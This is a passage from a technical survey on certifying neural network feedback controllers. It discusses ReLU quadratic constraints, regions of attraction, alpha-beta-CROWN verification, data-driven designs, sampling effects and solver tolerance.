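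A full matrix Q₀ could also replace Λ in controller design. The change of variables would then use the products of Q₀ with the controller's weights, and the designer would recover the weights by multiplying by Q₀⁻¹. However, imposing a layered structure would no longer be simple, because a zero entry in Dkvw no longer produces a zero entry in Q₀Dkvw.

### Constraints that hold only for ReLU

For a ReLU network, the constraints can start from the exact conditions that Detailleur and colleagues used for their balancing robot:

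w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w(v − w) = 0.

Each neuron's w and w − v are nonnegative, so multiplying these quantities across any two neurons gives further quadratic constraints, such as w₁w₂ ≥ 0 and w₁(w₂ − v₂) ≥ 0. The multiplier for the equality can have either sign, whereas the one for the sector inequality must be nonnegative.

For the cancelling pair, these facts already imply the slope constraint. Combining w₁(w₂ − x) ≥ 0 and w₂(w₁ − x) ≥ 0 with the two equalities gives −(w₁ − w₂)² ≥ 0. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that the matrices Q₀ add nothing once the solver can use all ReLU constraints of this kind.

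In the first of their 2024 papers, Vahedi Noori and colleagues compare gain bounds for a discrete-time system with four states and two ReLU neurons.

| Number of stacked steps N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain bound with Q₀ | 34.38 | 13.45 | 7.99 | 5.84 | 4.81 | 4.26 |
| Gain bound with ReLU constraints | 7.56 | 5.53 | 3.93 | 3.47 | 3.25 | 3.13 |

The true gain is at most 3.13, so the bound of 34.38 is at least 10.9 times as large. One sector constraint per neuron, which is equivalent to a diagonal Q₀, cannot give a bound below 34.38 here. The tighter bounds take little time to compute on this small system. As N increased from 1 to 6, the computing time rose from 0.28 to 0.61 seconds with Q₀ and from 0.82 to 1.25 seconds with the ReLU constraints.

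Their stability example shows an even larger gap. It is a loop with one neuron,

v(k+1) = 0.5v(k) − α[2w(k) + 0.92w(k−1)], w(k) = φ(v(k)),

and the question is how large the feedback strength α may be. For φ(v) = v the loop becomes unstable at α = 1/0.92 ≈ 1.087. This function has slope 1, so no constraint that holds for all slopes between 0 and 1 can certify a larger α.

With ReLU, the loop is stable for every α ≥ 0. The memory term w(k−1) is nonnegative once it comes from a ReLU output. From then on, if α > 0.25, a positive v(k) makes v(k+1) negative. The neuron's output drops to zero, v stays negative, and after one more step, its magnitude halves every time. If α ≤ 0.25, a positive v falls by at least half at each step until it reaches zero or turns negative.

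The certified limits approach this result only with many past values. With a single step, both kinds of constraint stop at 0.65. With twelve stacked steps, Q₀ reaches 0.89 and the ReLU constraints reach 181.5. Vahedi Noori and colleagues (2025) put the ReLU constraints into a filter and certified 221 with four past values, compared with 2.2 for four stacked steps. The Zames–Falb constraints stopped at 0.911 in that comparison, although the 2024 paper gives 1.087 as the best value in the literature. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) extends the filtered constraints to several neurons at once and reports tighter bounds than existing IQCs for a simple recurrent network.

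Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that only two functions satisfy every quadratic constraint that holds for a ReLU layer, the layer φ(v) itself and its mirror image −φ(−v). The mirror image satisfies them too because changing the sign of both the input v and the output w doesn't change a quadratic expression. A ReLU layer is linear once the signs of all neuron inputs are given, and n neurons have 2ⁿ sign patterns. A quadratic constraint therefore holds for the layer exactly when 2ⁿ matrices M, one for each pattern, are copositive, meaning that zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every z without negative entries.

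In a system with four neurons, this complete set of constraints certified stability up to a feedback strength of about 1.10, compared with 0.699 for the simpler ReLU constraints. Computing gain bounds for 20 values of the feedback strength took 22.1 seconds instead of 17.5. For a network with three neurons, an incremental version lowered the bound on the Lipschitz constant from 1.2528 to 1.1817 but increased the computation time from 0.3 to 3.6 seconds. The largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the new bound is exact to the digits given.

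Such accuracy is not feasible for larger networks. Checking copositivity is hard, so Vahedi Noori and colleagues replace it with a condition that an SDP can handle and that is exact for up to four neurons. The replacement adds one unknown symmetric matrix for each sign pattern. With 16 neurons, that would be 65,536 matrices with 136 independent entries each, or about 8.9 million unknowns.

These comparisons all use small academic systems without an uncertainty block for the plant. The constraints also don't apply to the RINNs that Junnarkar and colleagues tested, because those use tanh neurons. In a ReLU controller, the constraints would be easier to use in the final check than in the design, because (w₁ − v₁)(w₂ − v₂) ≥ 0 contains the product v₁v₂, which the design LMI can handle only under the same sign condition as for Mvv.

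### Computing cost

Even the plain sector test becomes expensive as the network grows. Each projection, as mentioned, has a cost of the order (np + nφ)⁶, where np is the number of plant states and nφ the number of neurons. For the check of a given controller, Junnarkar and colleagues give the order

(np² + nφ)²(np + nφ)².

Both estimates assume that the controller has as many states as the plant and that np and nφ are much larger than the numbers of the other signals.

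Both formulas multiply the square of the number of unknowns by the square of the matrix size. The check has about np² unknowns in P and nφ in Λ. In the projections, the controller's weights are also unknowns, and Dkvw alone has nφ² entries. A full matrix Q₀ in the check would add about as many unknowns, so the check would scale like a projection.

When neurons far outnumber states, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the computation for the check by about 16 and for a projection by about 64. In the pendulum experiment, which has two plant states, the formulas give factors of about 12 and 45 for going from 16 to 32 neurons. The total computation for training also depends on how often a reinforcement learning step leaves the certified set and requires a projection.

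Training with the penalty takes less computation, because the number of operations needed to find the largest eigenvalue grows only as about the cube of the matrix size. Junnarkar and colleagues also mention a 2022 result by Pauli and colleagues, who use a barrier function to turn training under SDP constraints into unconstrained training. The barrier function grows without limit as the controller approaches the edge of the certified set, so a small enough training step cannot take the controller outside the set.

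SDPs have handled much larger networks when used only to bound the Lipschitz constant. Vahedi Noori and colleagues cite work that extends such bounds to networks for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, and leave combining those techniques with their own constraints to future research. For a controller without memory, an engineer could compute a Lipschitz bound separately and enter the whole network into the closed-loop test as one norm-bounded block. The size of that test would no longer depend on the number of neurons, but the test would again fail to distinguish helpful feedback from harmful feedback.

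## Certificates that hold on a bounded region

Some blocks satisfy a useful quadratic constraint only over part of their input range. The sine lies in the sector [0, 1] only for angles between −π and π, and a motor follows its command only up to its maximum torque. A proof that uses such a constraint must also show that trajectories stay in the region where the constraint holds.

Suppose the actuator for the earlier plant ẋ = x + u + d, with e = x and the controller u = −3x, can deliver at most 1 in either direction. It then delivers sat(u), which equals u when |u| ≤ 1 and the sign of u otherwise. Once x exceeds 1, the state grows even without a disturbance, whatever the controller commands. No gain bound can therefore hold for every disturbance, and the matrix inequality has no solution. The sector [0, 1] that contains sat also contains the zero function, which represents an actuator that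 delivers nothing and leaves the plant unstable.

A narrower sector holds on a bounded interval. If |x| ≤ r, with r between 1/3 and 1, the command is at most 3r in magnitude, and sat lies in the sector [1/(3r), 1]. The loop then behaves like ẋ = −kx + d with k between 1/r − 1 and 2. The storage function V = px² satisfies the gain inequality with p = γ = r/(1 − r) at every point of the interval and for every d.

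This does not yet prove a gain bound, because the state can leave the interval. If the system starts from rest, a constant disturbance of 1 pushes x past 1/3, where the actuator reaches its limit and the loop becomes ẋ = x. The state then grows exponentially and leaves the interval. The proof also needs robust forward invariance, the property that trajectories starting in a set stay in it for every allowed disturbance and uncertainty. At x = r, the state moves at the rate r − 1 + d, so the interval is invariant if |d| never exceeds 1 − r.

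| Half-width r of the interval | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified gain | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Largest disturbance allowed at any moment | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Enlarging the region loosens the gain bound and reduces the disturbances that the guarantee covers.

An engineer can also limit the total energy of the disturbance instead of its size at each moment. If the system starts at rest, the dissipation inequality gives V(x(T)) ≤ γ² ∫₀ᵀ |d|² dt for as long as the state stays in the interval. For r = 0.5 this becomes x(T)² ≤ ∫₀ᵀ |d|² dt, so a disturbance with total energy below 0.25 cannot push the state out of the interval. This argument needs no extra matrix condition, but it does not cover a steady wind indefinitely, because the wind's total energy eventually exceeds any limit.

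### The missing condition in the 2024 pendulum design

The matrix inequality in the 2024 design of Junnarkar and colleagues contains no invariance condition. For the pendulum, which has no disturbance or torque limit in their model, the certificate proves only that V does not increase while the angle is within ±π, where the sector bound on the sine holds. A conclusion about whole trajectories also requires a level set of states with V(x) ≤ ρ in which every angle is within ±π. A trajectory that starts in such a set cannot leave it, because V would have to increase while the angle is still within ±π.

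The largest value of x₁² on the set xᵀPx ≤ ρ is ρ(P⁻¹)₁₁, so the largest suitable ρ is π²/(P⁻¹)₁₁. This is positive for every P ≻ 0, so the conclusion that the upright position is stable is correct. But stability only concerns states near the equilibrium, and Junnarkar and colleagues do not report whether the guarantee covers all their training runs, which start up to 108° from vertical.

The conditioning parameter t = 1.5 limits the region that this argument can certify. If the controller's memory starts at zero, V equals xpᵀSxp. The projection enforces S ≻ 2.25R⁻¹, where R is the upper left block of P⁻¹. The largest initial angle in the level set is therefore less than π/1.5, or 120°, and may be much smaller. This limit applies only to a P from the projection, because a P that the solver finds for a fixed controller need not satisfy the condition involving t.

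With unlimited torque, a global certificate may be possible. The ratio sin(v)/v never falls below about −0.217, so the sine lies in the sector [−0.22, 1] at every angle. The corresponding matrix, [0.44 0.78; 0.78 −2], has a positive upper left entry, so the design LMI can use it. The controller would have to tolerate any gravity term between −4.3x₁ and 19.6x₁, instead of between 0 and 19.6x₁. If the torque is limited, however, a local certificate may be the most any method can prove.

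### Regions of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of initial states from which the loop returns to its equilibrium. Yin and colleagues find an ellipsoid inside this region in four steps:

1. Choose a bound on the inputs of the neurons in the first layer.
2. Carry this bound through the network. If a tanh neuron's input is within ±1, its output is within ±0.76. A neuron in the next layer with weights 2 and −1 on two such outputs, and no bias, then has an input within ±2.28.
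3. Use these ranges to narrow each neuron's sector. On the range ±v̄, tanh lies in the sector [tanh(v̄)/v̄, 1], which is [0.76, 1] for v̄ = 1 and [0.43, 1] for v̄ = 2.28.
4. Solve an SDP for P and the activation multipliers. One LMI makes V(x) = xᵀPx decrease at every step, and the others keep the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside the region where the bound from step 1 holds.

The containment conditions in step 4 are the LMIs [r² W; Wᵀ P] ⪰ 0 from the introduction to matrix tools, one for each neuron in the first layer. The later layers need none because their ranges follow from those of the first layer. If the state is in the ellipsoid at step k, every narrowed sector holds, so V falls and the state is still in the ellipsoid at step k + 1. By induction, the ellipsoid is invariant and every trajectory that starts in it converges to the equilibrium.

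As with the interval above, a tight bound makes the neurons almost linear but confines the ellipsoid to a small region, while a loose bound leaves the sectors too wide. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of bounds and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

The example uses a pendulum with the same mass and length as the one in the 2024 design, a torque limit of 0.7 Nm and a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. Holding the pendulum horizontal would take 0.736 Nm, so the motor cannot hold it at rest between 72° and 108° from vertical. The analysis assumes angles up to 0.73 rad (42°) and first-layer inputs up to 0.1. The uncertainty block contains the difference θ − sin(θ), which lies in the sector [0, 0.087] over this range. The saturation lies in the sector [0.7/ū, 1], where ū is the largest command the network can give under the assumed bounds. The resulting ellipsoid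 satisfies both assumptions, which completes the proof.

Their other example is a car that keeps its lane at 28 m/s, with four states, a steering limit of 30° and an unknown actuator error of up to 10%. Here they add a constraint that links each neuron's input and output at successive time steps, a special case of the Zames–Falb constraints. It increased the determinant of the inverse ellipsoid matrix from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶, so the ellipsoid's volume grew by a factor of about 1.9. The largest bound on the first layer's inputs for which the SDP had a solution rose from 0.67 to 1.4. The constraint requires one extra state for each of the 64 neurons. The analysis sets the road's curvature, a disturbance, to zero, so it proves stability but does not bound the response to bends.

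For positive systems, where states that start nonnegative stay nonnegative, two simple matrix checks can replace the SDP. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) bounds the whole network's output between γ₁y and γ₂y over a range of measurements y. For a plant ẋ = Ax + Bu with y = Cx and nonnegative B and C, it requires that A + Bγ₁C has no negative entries off the diagonal and that every eigenvalue of A + Bγ₂C has a negative real part. Trajectories whose measurements stay in this range then converge exponentially.

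A trajectory can leave the range where the sector bound holds before it converges, so that range is not a region of attraction. In the two-state example of Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues, y is the sum of the states and the sector bound holds up to y = 12.2, but the guarantee covers only nonnegative initial states with y ≤ 5.12. They report a larger region than the method of Yin and colleagues gives, and a computing time of 0.0005 seconds compared with 1.03 seconds. They obtain a still larger region from a quadratic function, but the algorithm checks only sampled points on the boundary, so that region is an unproven estimate.

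### Dissipativity on a bounded set

In their 2026 paper on adversarial training, Junnarkar and colleagues extend local certificates from stability to general supply rates. They call a loop robustly dissipative on a set of states and a set of disturbances if trajectories never leave the set of states and the dissipation inequality holds along them, for every uncertainty block under consideration. The set of states is a level set V(x) ≤ ρ, and the disturbances satisfy |d| ≤ d̄ at every step. Writing x⁺ for the state one step later, the two conditions are

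V(x⁺) ≤ ρ (invariance)
V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ s(d, e) (performance)

for every x in the level set, every allowed d and every output w of the uncertainty block that satisfies its quadratic constraint. By the same induction as before, the state stays in the level set, so the performance condition holds at every step and adds up to the dissipation inequality.

For stability, the supply rate s is zero, and the performance condition implies that the level set V(x) ≤ ρ is invariant because V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) ≤ ρ. With a gain supply rate, the performance condition does not imply invariance, since V may rise by up to γ²|d|² in one step. If a constraint on the uncertainty block holds only locally, a further condition must keep the block's input within the range where the constraint holds, for every state in the level set.

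For comparison, Junnarkar and colleagues also derive LMIs for both conditions. The one for invariance proves

V(x⁺) ≤ aV(x) + b|d|²

with nonnegative numbers a and b that satisfy aρ + bd̄² ≤ ρ. Since V(x) ≤ ρ and |d| ≤ d̄, it follows that V(x⁺) ≤ ρ. The product aρ is not linear in the unknowns, so they find the largest feasible ρ by bisection.

The conditions do not require V to be quadratic. The paper uses

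V(x) = xᵀPx · (1 + α tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0))),

where ψ is a neural network and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The factor in brackets always lies between 1 − α and 1 + α, so V is positive away from the origin and its level sets are bounded, whatever the weights of ψ. The earlier system ẋ = −(x + x³) + d shows why the factor helps. Its storage function V = x² + ½x⁴ has this form for |x| < 1, with P = 1, α = 0.5 and a network for which tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0)) = x². The factor also has limits. For α = 0.5, a level set always lies between two ellipsoids of the same shape, the outer one √3 times as wide as the inner one.

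### Proving an inequality box by box

With a neural factor in V, the conditions are no longer matrix inequalities. Junnarkar and colleagues check them with α,β-CROWN, a program that proves a function is positive throughout a box, a region where each variable has a lower and an upper limit. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The program breaks the function into elementary operations and encloses each nonlinear one between two linear functions. Combining these enclosures gives a linear lower bound on the whole function, whose minimum over the box lies at a corner and is quick to compute. If this minimum is positive, the proof for the box is complete. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again on the parts, where the enclosures fit more closely.

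The pair of neurons that cancel, from the discussion of conservatism, makes a small example. Let

F(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.3 on −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

F is always 0.3, but suppose the program treats the two neurons separately. On this interval ReLU(x) is at least αx for any α between 0 and 1 (a different α from the one in V) and at most (x + 1)/2. Using the lower bound for one neuron and the upper bound for the other gives

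F(x) ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.3.

The best choice, α = ½, makes the right-hand side −0.2, so the test is inconclusive. After a split at x = 0, ReLU is exactly 0 on the left half and x on the right. Both halves give F = 0.3, which completes the proof. The SDP with one sector constraint per neuron has no similar way to remove its loss.

The program can also split on the sign of a neuron's input instead of on the variables. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced an efficient way to use the resulting sign condition, by adding it to the linear bound with a weight β ≥ 0. Every such β gives a valid bound, as with the multipliers in the matrix inequality, so the program can adjust α and β together to tighten the bound. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the splitting continues until the program has verified every part or found a counterexample. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle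 tens of thousands of parts at once.

Each condition also has to become a single function on a box. The statement "if V(x) ≤ ρ and |d| ≤ d̄, then V(x⁺) ≤ ρ" becomes a combination of maxima and minima, which ReLU functions can express. The output w of the uncertainty block has no fixed bounds, so for a block with |w| ≤ 0.25|v|, the paper sets w = 0.25w̃v with w̃ between −1 and 1, which produces exactly the allowed values. The computation uses the sine, the saturation and the neurons directly, without sector bounds. Only the uncertainty with no known equation still needs a quadratic constraint.

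### Training on counterexamples

Training adjusts the controller, P, ψ and any multipliers together. The initial controller and quadratic storage function come from an LMI design, and the last layer of ψ starts at zero, so V is initially quadratic. Let φ be the function that must be positive for both conditions to hold. The training loss penalises negative values of φ at randomly sampled points.

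Random points can miss a thin region where φ is negative, so training also searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly moves a point in the direction that lowers φ and returns it to the box if it leaves. A buffer keeps the worst points for later training steps.

The loss terms described so far do not reward a large region, so another term takes 1,024 fixed states in a band around the edge of the initially certified region and penalises those outside the current level set. Once the search has found no counterexample for several rounds in a row, the algorithm simulates trajectories from a larger box and keeps the ones that converge. The next box encloses these trajectories, up to a maximum growth factor. Training ends when the box stops growing.

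Training does not prove that the certificate holds, so Junnarkar and colleagues then fix all parameters and search for the largest ρ by bisection. For each candidate ρ, they first use projected gradient descent to look for a counterexample. If they find none, they use α,β-CROWN to attempt a proof.

### Certified areas

Both experiments use a pendulum with the same mass and length as before, a friction coefficient of 0.1 Nms/rad, a torque limit of 0.75 Nm and steps of 0.01 s. The controller measures angle and angular velocity, and has two states and eight ReLU neurons. The gain experiment requires a gain of at most γ = 100 from the disturbance torque, which is at most 0.075 Nm, to the angle and angular velocity. The stability experiment has no disturbance, but an unknown block can change the applied torque by up to 25%. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular velocity,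 in rad·rad/s, and the total time for training and verification.

| Method | Area, gain bound | Minutes | Area, stability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| α,β-CROWN, trained storage function | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| α,β-CROWN, trained storage function and controller | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

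Most of the improvement comes from the verifier. With the controller and the storage function unchanged, replacing the LMI with α,β-CROWN enlarges the area by a factor of 51 in the gain experiment and about 7.5 in the stability experiment. Training both the controller and the storage function then enlarges the area by a further 52% and 35%, respectively.

These factors do not compare α,β-CROWN with the best possible LMI. The storage function comes from a design that ignores the torque limit, and the LMI method optimizes only the multipliers and the size of the level set. Also optimizing P to enlarge the region, as Yin and colleagues do, might certify a larger area.

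The verifier certifies nearly all of the area in which projected gradient descent finds no counterexample (8.2 of 8.2 before training, and 12.5 of 13.1 after training both parts). A much larger certified region would therefore require a different storage function or controller, and the torque limit restricts any controller. Against the worst disturbance, the motor can hold the pendulum at rest only up to about 67° from vertical, or about 50° if the uncertainty removes a quarter of the torque. This lower limit helps to explain the smaller areas in the stability experiment.

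The gain bound of 100 is loose. Under a constant disturbance of 0.075 Nm, it allows a performance output of size 7.5 at every step, whereas a pendulum hanging straight down at rest has an output of size π. For large disturbances, the invariance condition confines the pendulum, and the gain bound adds information mainly for small ones. At 0.001 Nm, it limits the long-run root-mean-square output to 0.1.

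### Gaps in the verification

α,β-CROWN proves strict inequalities, but both sides of the performance condition are zero at the origin, so Junnarkar and colleagues exclude a small ball around it. The ball contains combined vectors (x, w, d) with squared length below about 0.001, so its radius is about 0.03. Invariance is hardly in doubt there, since V is far below ρ. But a trajectory that stayed in the ball forever without a disturbance could give e infinite energy, and the verified inequalities do not rule this out. The verification in the stability experiment shows that trajectories approach a small neighbourhood of the origin, but not that they converge to it. Covering the excluded ball requires a separate proof for small signals, where the sine is nearly linear and the motor does not saturate.

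The state boxes are another weak point. To save time, the verification uses a tight box around the level set, which the algorithm finds by sampling points with V(x) ≤ ρ and adding a small margin. If the samples miss part of the level set and the margin does not cover it, the program never checks that part, and the induction fails for trajectories that enter it. Since V(x) ≥ (1 − α)xᵀPx, the level set lies inside the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ ρ/(1 − α), so a box around this ellipsoid would be a rigorous alternative that needs no sampling. This box would be larger, so the verification would take longer.

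The areas in the table may also overstate the guarantee if the controller's memory, which is part of the state, always starts at zero. A plant state counts as certified if at least one value of the memory places the combined state in the level set. In these experiments the controller measures the whole plant state, so an engineer could choose a suitable starting value for the memory.

Neither experiment combines a disturbance requirement with model uncertainty. The theorem covers the combination, but the amount of computation required and the size of the resulting region are unknown. The method also requires constraints on the uncertainty block that hold at every step, so it does not yet cover uncertain dynamics with memory, such as those of the flexible rod. Junnarkar and colleagues leave the extension to integral quadratic constraints for future work.

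The method may also not scale to larger plants and controllers. The verified functions depend on five variables: the two plant states, the two controller states, and either the disturbance or w̃. Halving a box along every axis produces 32 parts in five dimensions and 1,024 in ten, although the program does not have to split every box or every axis. The stability certificate for the trained controller, which has only eight neurons, took 96 minutes to verify on a current high-end graphics card, while the LMI test took about two seconds.

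## What a valid certificate leaves unproved

A certificate guarantees the limit that the supply rate places on the response only if the plant belongs to the modelled set, the controller runs as the equations describe, and the computed matrices satisfy the inequality exactly. A certified controller can still perform poorly if one of these conditions fails or if the supply rate leaves out something that matters.

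### The real plant may lie outside the set

For the plant ẋ = x + u + wp + d with |wp| ≤ 0.5|x|, the controller u = −3x has a certified gain of 2/3. If the real uncertainty reaches 0.6|x|, the gain rises slightly, to 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71. But if u takes effect 0.44 time units late, the loop is unstable. The delay adds an error of 3x(t) − 3x(t − 0.44), which can be nonzero when x(t) = 0, so no bound of the form |wp| ≤ δ|x| covers it. The uncertainty set must include a constraint with memory, like the one for the lagging actuator.

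Designers usually derive the set from parameter tolerances or from a more detailed model, as with the flexible rod. Measurements can show that the set is too small, but not that it is large enough, because they cover only the motions in the experiment. An engineer who records x, u and d can compute wp = ẋ − x − u − d and check whether |wp| ever exceeds 0.5|x|. One clear violation refutes the model. If nobody measured d, a large enough disturbance could explain any deviation, so the test also needs a bound on d.

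If the disturbance has a known bound, recorded data can define the set of possible plants. In *Dynamic Output-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Dissipativity and H2 Performance from Noisy Input-State Data*, Kristović, Jokić and Lazar (2025) consider the discrete-time plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + B₁d(k) with unknown A and B. They record the input and state during an experiment and assume a known quadratic bound on the unmeasured disturbance d. They design one linear controller that makes the loop dissipative for every pair (A, B) that could have produced the record under that bound.

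A plant with one state, x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) + d(k), shows how this works. Suppose that x = 1 and u = 0 led to a next state of 1.2, and that x = 0 and u = 1 led to 0.9. If the two disturbances had a total energy of at most 0.01, then

(a − 1.2)² + (b − 0.9)² ≤ 0.01,

so the possible plants form a disc of radius 0.1. The controller u = −(4/3)x gives the loop x(k+1) = (a − 4b/3)x(k) + d(k). The factor in brackets is zero at the centre of the disc and never exceeds 0.167 in magnitude. With e = x, the storage function 1.2x² certifies a gain of 1.2 for the whole disc.

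In general, one quadratic matrix inequality describes the set of possible plants. A matrix version of the S-procedure combines this inequality with the dissipation condition using a single multiplier, and this step adds no conservatism as long as one quadratic storage function must serve every plant in the set. The solver treats the resulting LMIs for one value of the multiplier at a time. The experiment must also vary the state and input enough that noise-free data would determine A and B. The finished controller needs only the measurement y, although the design used the whole state.

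Kristović, Jokić and Lazar (2026), in *Dynamic Output-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Dissipativity and H2 Performance from Noisy Input-Output Data*, replace the state with a substitute built from past inputs, outputs and disturbances. But the experiment must then record the disturbance that appears in the requirement, and only a separate noise term may remain unmeasured. They argue that this is often realistic, since the disturbance may be a reference signal, or a road profile that engineers choose when they test a car's suspension.

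Both methods assume a noise bound and linearity instead of a known model. If a is 1.4 in the example, a disturbance of −0.2 would account for the first measurement, but its energy of 0.04 exceeds the assumed bound. The real plant then lies outside the disc, and with b = 0.9 its gain is 1.25. The controllers in both papers are linear, but the test for neural networks can also use a set of plants like this disc. In the example, the deviation from the central plant is a block with inputs x and u and a norm bound of 0.1.

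### A continuous-time proof and a sampled controller

The continuous-time guarantees of Junnarkar and colleagues do not strictly apply to their simulations, which compute the plant and controller separately over each time step and hold the inputs to both constant during the step.

For the plant ẋ = x + u + d with u = −3x, the effect is easy to calculate. If the controller measures x every T time units and holds u in between, then without a disturbance

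x(k+1) = (3 − 2eᵀ)x(k),

where the exponent T is the sampling period and does not denote a transpose. The loop is stable only for T < ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The table gives the gain at the sampling instants for disturbances that are constant between samples. In continuous time the gain is 0.5.

| Sampling period T | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 2.3 | unstable |

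A general result covers nonlinear loops and controllers with memory. As Laila and Nešić show in *A note on preservation of dissipation inequalities under sampling*, a continuous-time certificate survives in a weaker form. Choose any bounds on the states and disturbances and any ν > 0. For every sufficiently short sampling period T, the storage function then satisfies

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ (supply over the interval) + νT.

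The numerical update of the controller's memory must also approximate the exact update closely enough. The proof gives a maximum sampling period, though Laila and Nešić warn that it may be shorter than necessary. For an uncertain plant, the same period must work for every block in the set.

The form of the result depends on how the disturbance enters the controller. If the disturbance affects the measurement directly, its rate of change must be bounded. A low-pass filter, which is standard in sampled systems, can ensure this. *Open- and Closed-Loop Dissipation Inequalities Under Sampling and Controller Emulation* (Laila, Nešić and Teel, 2002) extends the framework to systems without a feedback controller.

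The extra term νT accumulates. After a time t, the energy bound is looser by νt, so it no longer proves that the output has finite energy when the disturbance stops. The problem is worse for passivity. In *Sampled-data control of nonlinear systems*, Nešić and Teel compare ν to an endless source of energy, which contradicts the idea of a passive system.

The integrator ẋ = u with output y = x is passive in continuous time, with storage function V = ½x². It becomes an unlimited source of energy if u is held constant over each sampling period T and the supply uy is calculated from the value of y at the start of the period. Starting from x = 0, applying u = 1 for one period and u = −1 for the next gives a supply of 0 in the first period and −T² in the second, and returns the state to zero. Repeating this cycle extracts an average power of T/2 indefinitely.

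A margin in the continuous-time certificate solves the problem. If the output is y = x + δu with δ ≥ T/2, the sampled integrator is passive again, because the term δu² offsets the sampling error. Nešić and Teel prove more generally that if the continuous-time inequality holds with additional locally quadratic margins in the state and the input, a short enough period preserves half of each margin and eliminates ν. Their bounds suggest the same remedy for an L2 gain. For a quadratic V and disturbances that are constant between samples, the sampling error is at most T(K₁|x|² + K₂|d|²) for constants K₁ and K₂, so a certificate with a margin in both x and d can offset it.

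*Passivity-Based Analysis of Sampled and Quantized Control Implementations* (2018) expresses the loss of passivity as an explicit function of the sampling period T and also covers signal rounding. *On feedback passivation under sampling* (2021) adds correction terms in powers of T to the controller. Holding the continuous-time command constant between samples brings the state into a ball around the equilibrium whose radius is proportional to T. With p correction terms, the radius scales as T to the power p + 1.

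The alternative is to certify a discrete-time model from the start. For an LTI plant with held inputs, the exact model is available. For a nonlinear plant it usually isn't, and a small step does not make an approximate model safe. Nešić and Teel give the example of a triple integrator with the controller

u = −x₁/T³ − 3x₂/T² − 3x₃/T.

In the simplest approximate model, this controller brings every state to zero in three steps. In the exact model, the loop has an eigenvalue of about −2.64 for every sampling period T, so the state grows without bound. Shortening T doesn't help because the controller's gains grow as it shrinks. A fixed continuous-time controller avoids this particular problem.

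### The solver's numbers are approximate

An SDP solver works with rounded numbers and stops when the remaining violations fall below a tolerance. That matters most when it has minimised γ, because the optimal matrix is singular. For the loop ẋ = −2x + d, the optimum p = γ = 0.5 gives

[−1 0.5; 0.5 −0.25],

which has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. With γ² = 0.2499, that eigenvalue becomes about 0.00008. A solver with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept this value, although it corresponds to a gain that is slightly too small to be true.

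The remedy is to give up a little performance. After finding the smallest γ, the engineer raises it by, say, 1% and solves again for the largest ε for which the matrix is at most −εI. In the example, γ = 0.505 and p = 0.5 make the larger eigenvalue about −0.004, which is much larger in magnitude than typical rounding errors.

A separate check can then turn the solver's output, a short list of numbers, into a proof that doesn't require trusting the solver. Since every floating-point number is a fraction, a computer can substitute P, λ, Λ and the weights into the inequality and perform row elimination in exact arithmetic. The negated matrix is positive definite exactly when all the pivots, the diagonal entries that this elimination produces, are positive. For γ = 0.505, the negated matrix is [1 −0.5; −0.5 0.255025], with pivots 1 and 0.005025. The check must also confirm that P is positive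 semidefinite and that the multipliers are nonnegative. Plant parameters that are not exact fractions must be represented by intervals or included in the uncertainty block.

The controller's arithmetic is approximate too. Junnarkar and colleagues compute the implicit layer with an iterative method, which stops before reaching the exact solution of wk = φ(vk). The command sent to the plant therefore differs slightly from the certified one. An engineer can treat the difference as another disturbance, or choose a layered network, which needs no iteration. Rounding errors remain, but they are usually much smaller than the error from stopping the iteration early.

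### The requirement may be the wrong one

An L2 gain limits energy, while engineers often care about peaks. For the loop with one neuron, u = −3x + tanh(x), and the uncertainty |wp| ≤ 0.5|x|, the certificate had p = γ = 2. If the loop starts at rest, the storage function gives 2x(T)² ≤ 4‖d‖², where ‖d‖ is the size of the disturbance up to time T. Hence

|x(T)| ≤ √2 ‖d‖.

This bound is useful for a short gust but not for a disturbance that never ends, and the earlier energy limit for the bounded interval has the same limitation. A constant disturbance of 0.05 has size 0.5 after 100 time units and 5 after 10,000. The bound therefore rises from 0.71 to 7.1, even though the state settles at 0.0993.

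A bound on the peak needs a different inequality. In this loop, V = px² satisfies V̇ ≤ −px² + 2pxd for every allowed uncertainty. Since 2xd ≤ x²/2 + 2d²,

V̇ ≤ −½V + 2pd².

If |d| never exceeds d̄, V cannot rise above 4pd̄², so |x| ≤ 2d̄ at all times. For d̄ = 0.05 this bound is 0.1, close to the actual 0.0993. The general test adds the term aP to AᵀP + PA, and the solver runs with several values of the decay rate a. The argument works directly when the constraints on the blocks hold at every moment. For a block with memory, the integral constraint must hold with the extra weight e^(at), which an ordinary IQC does not ensure.

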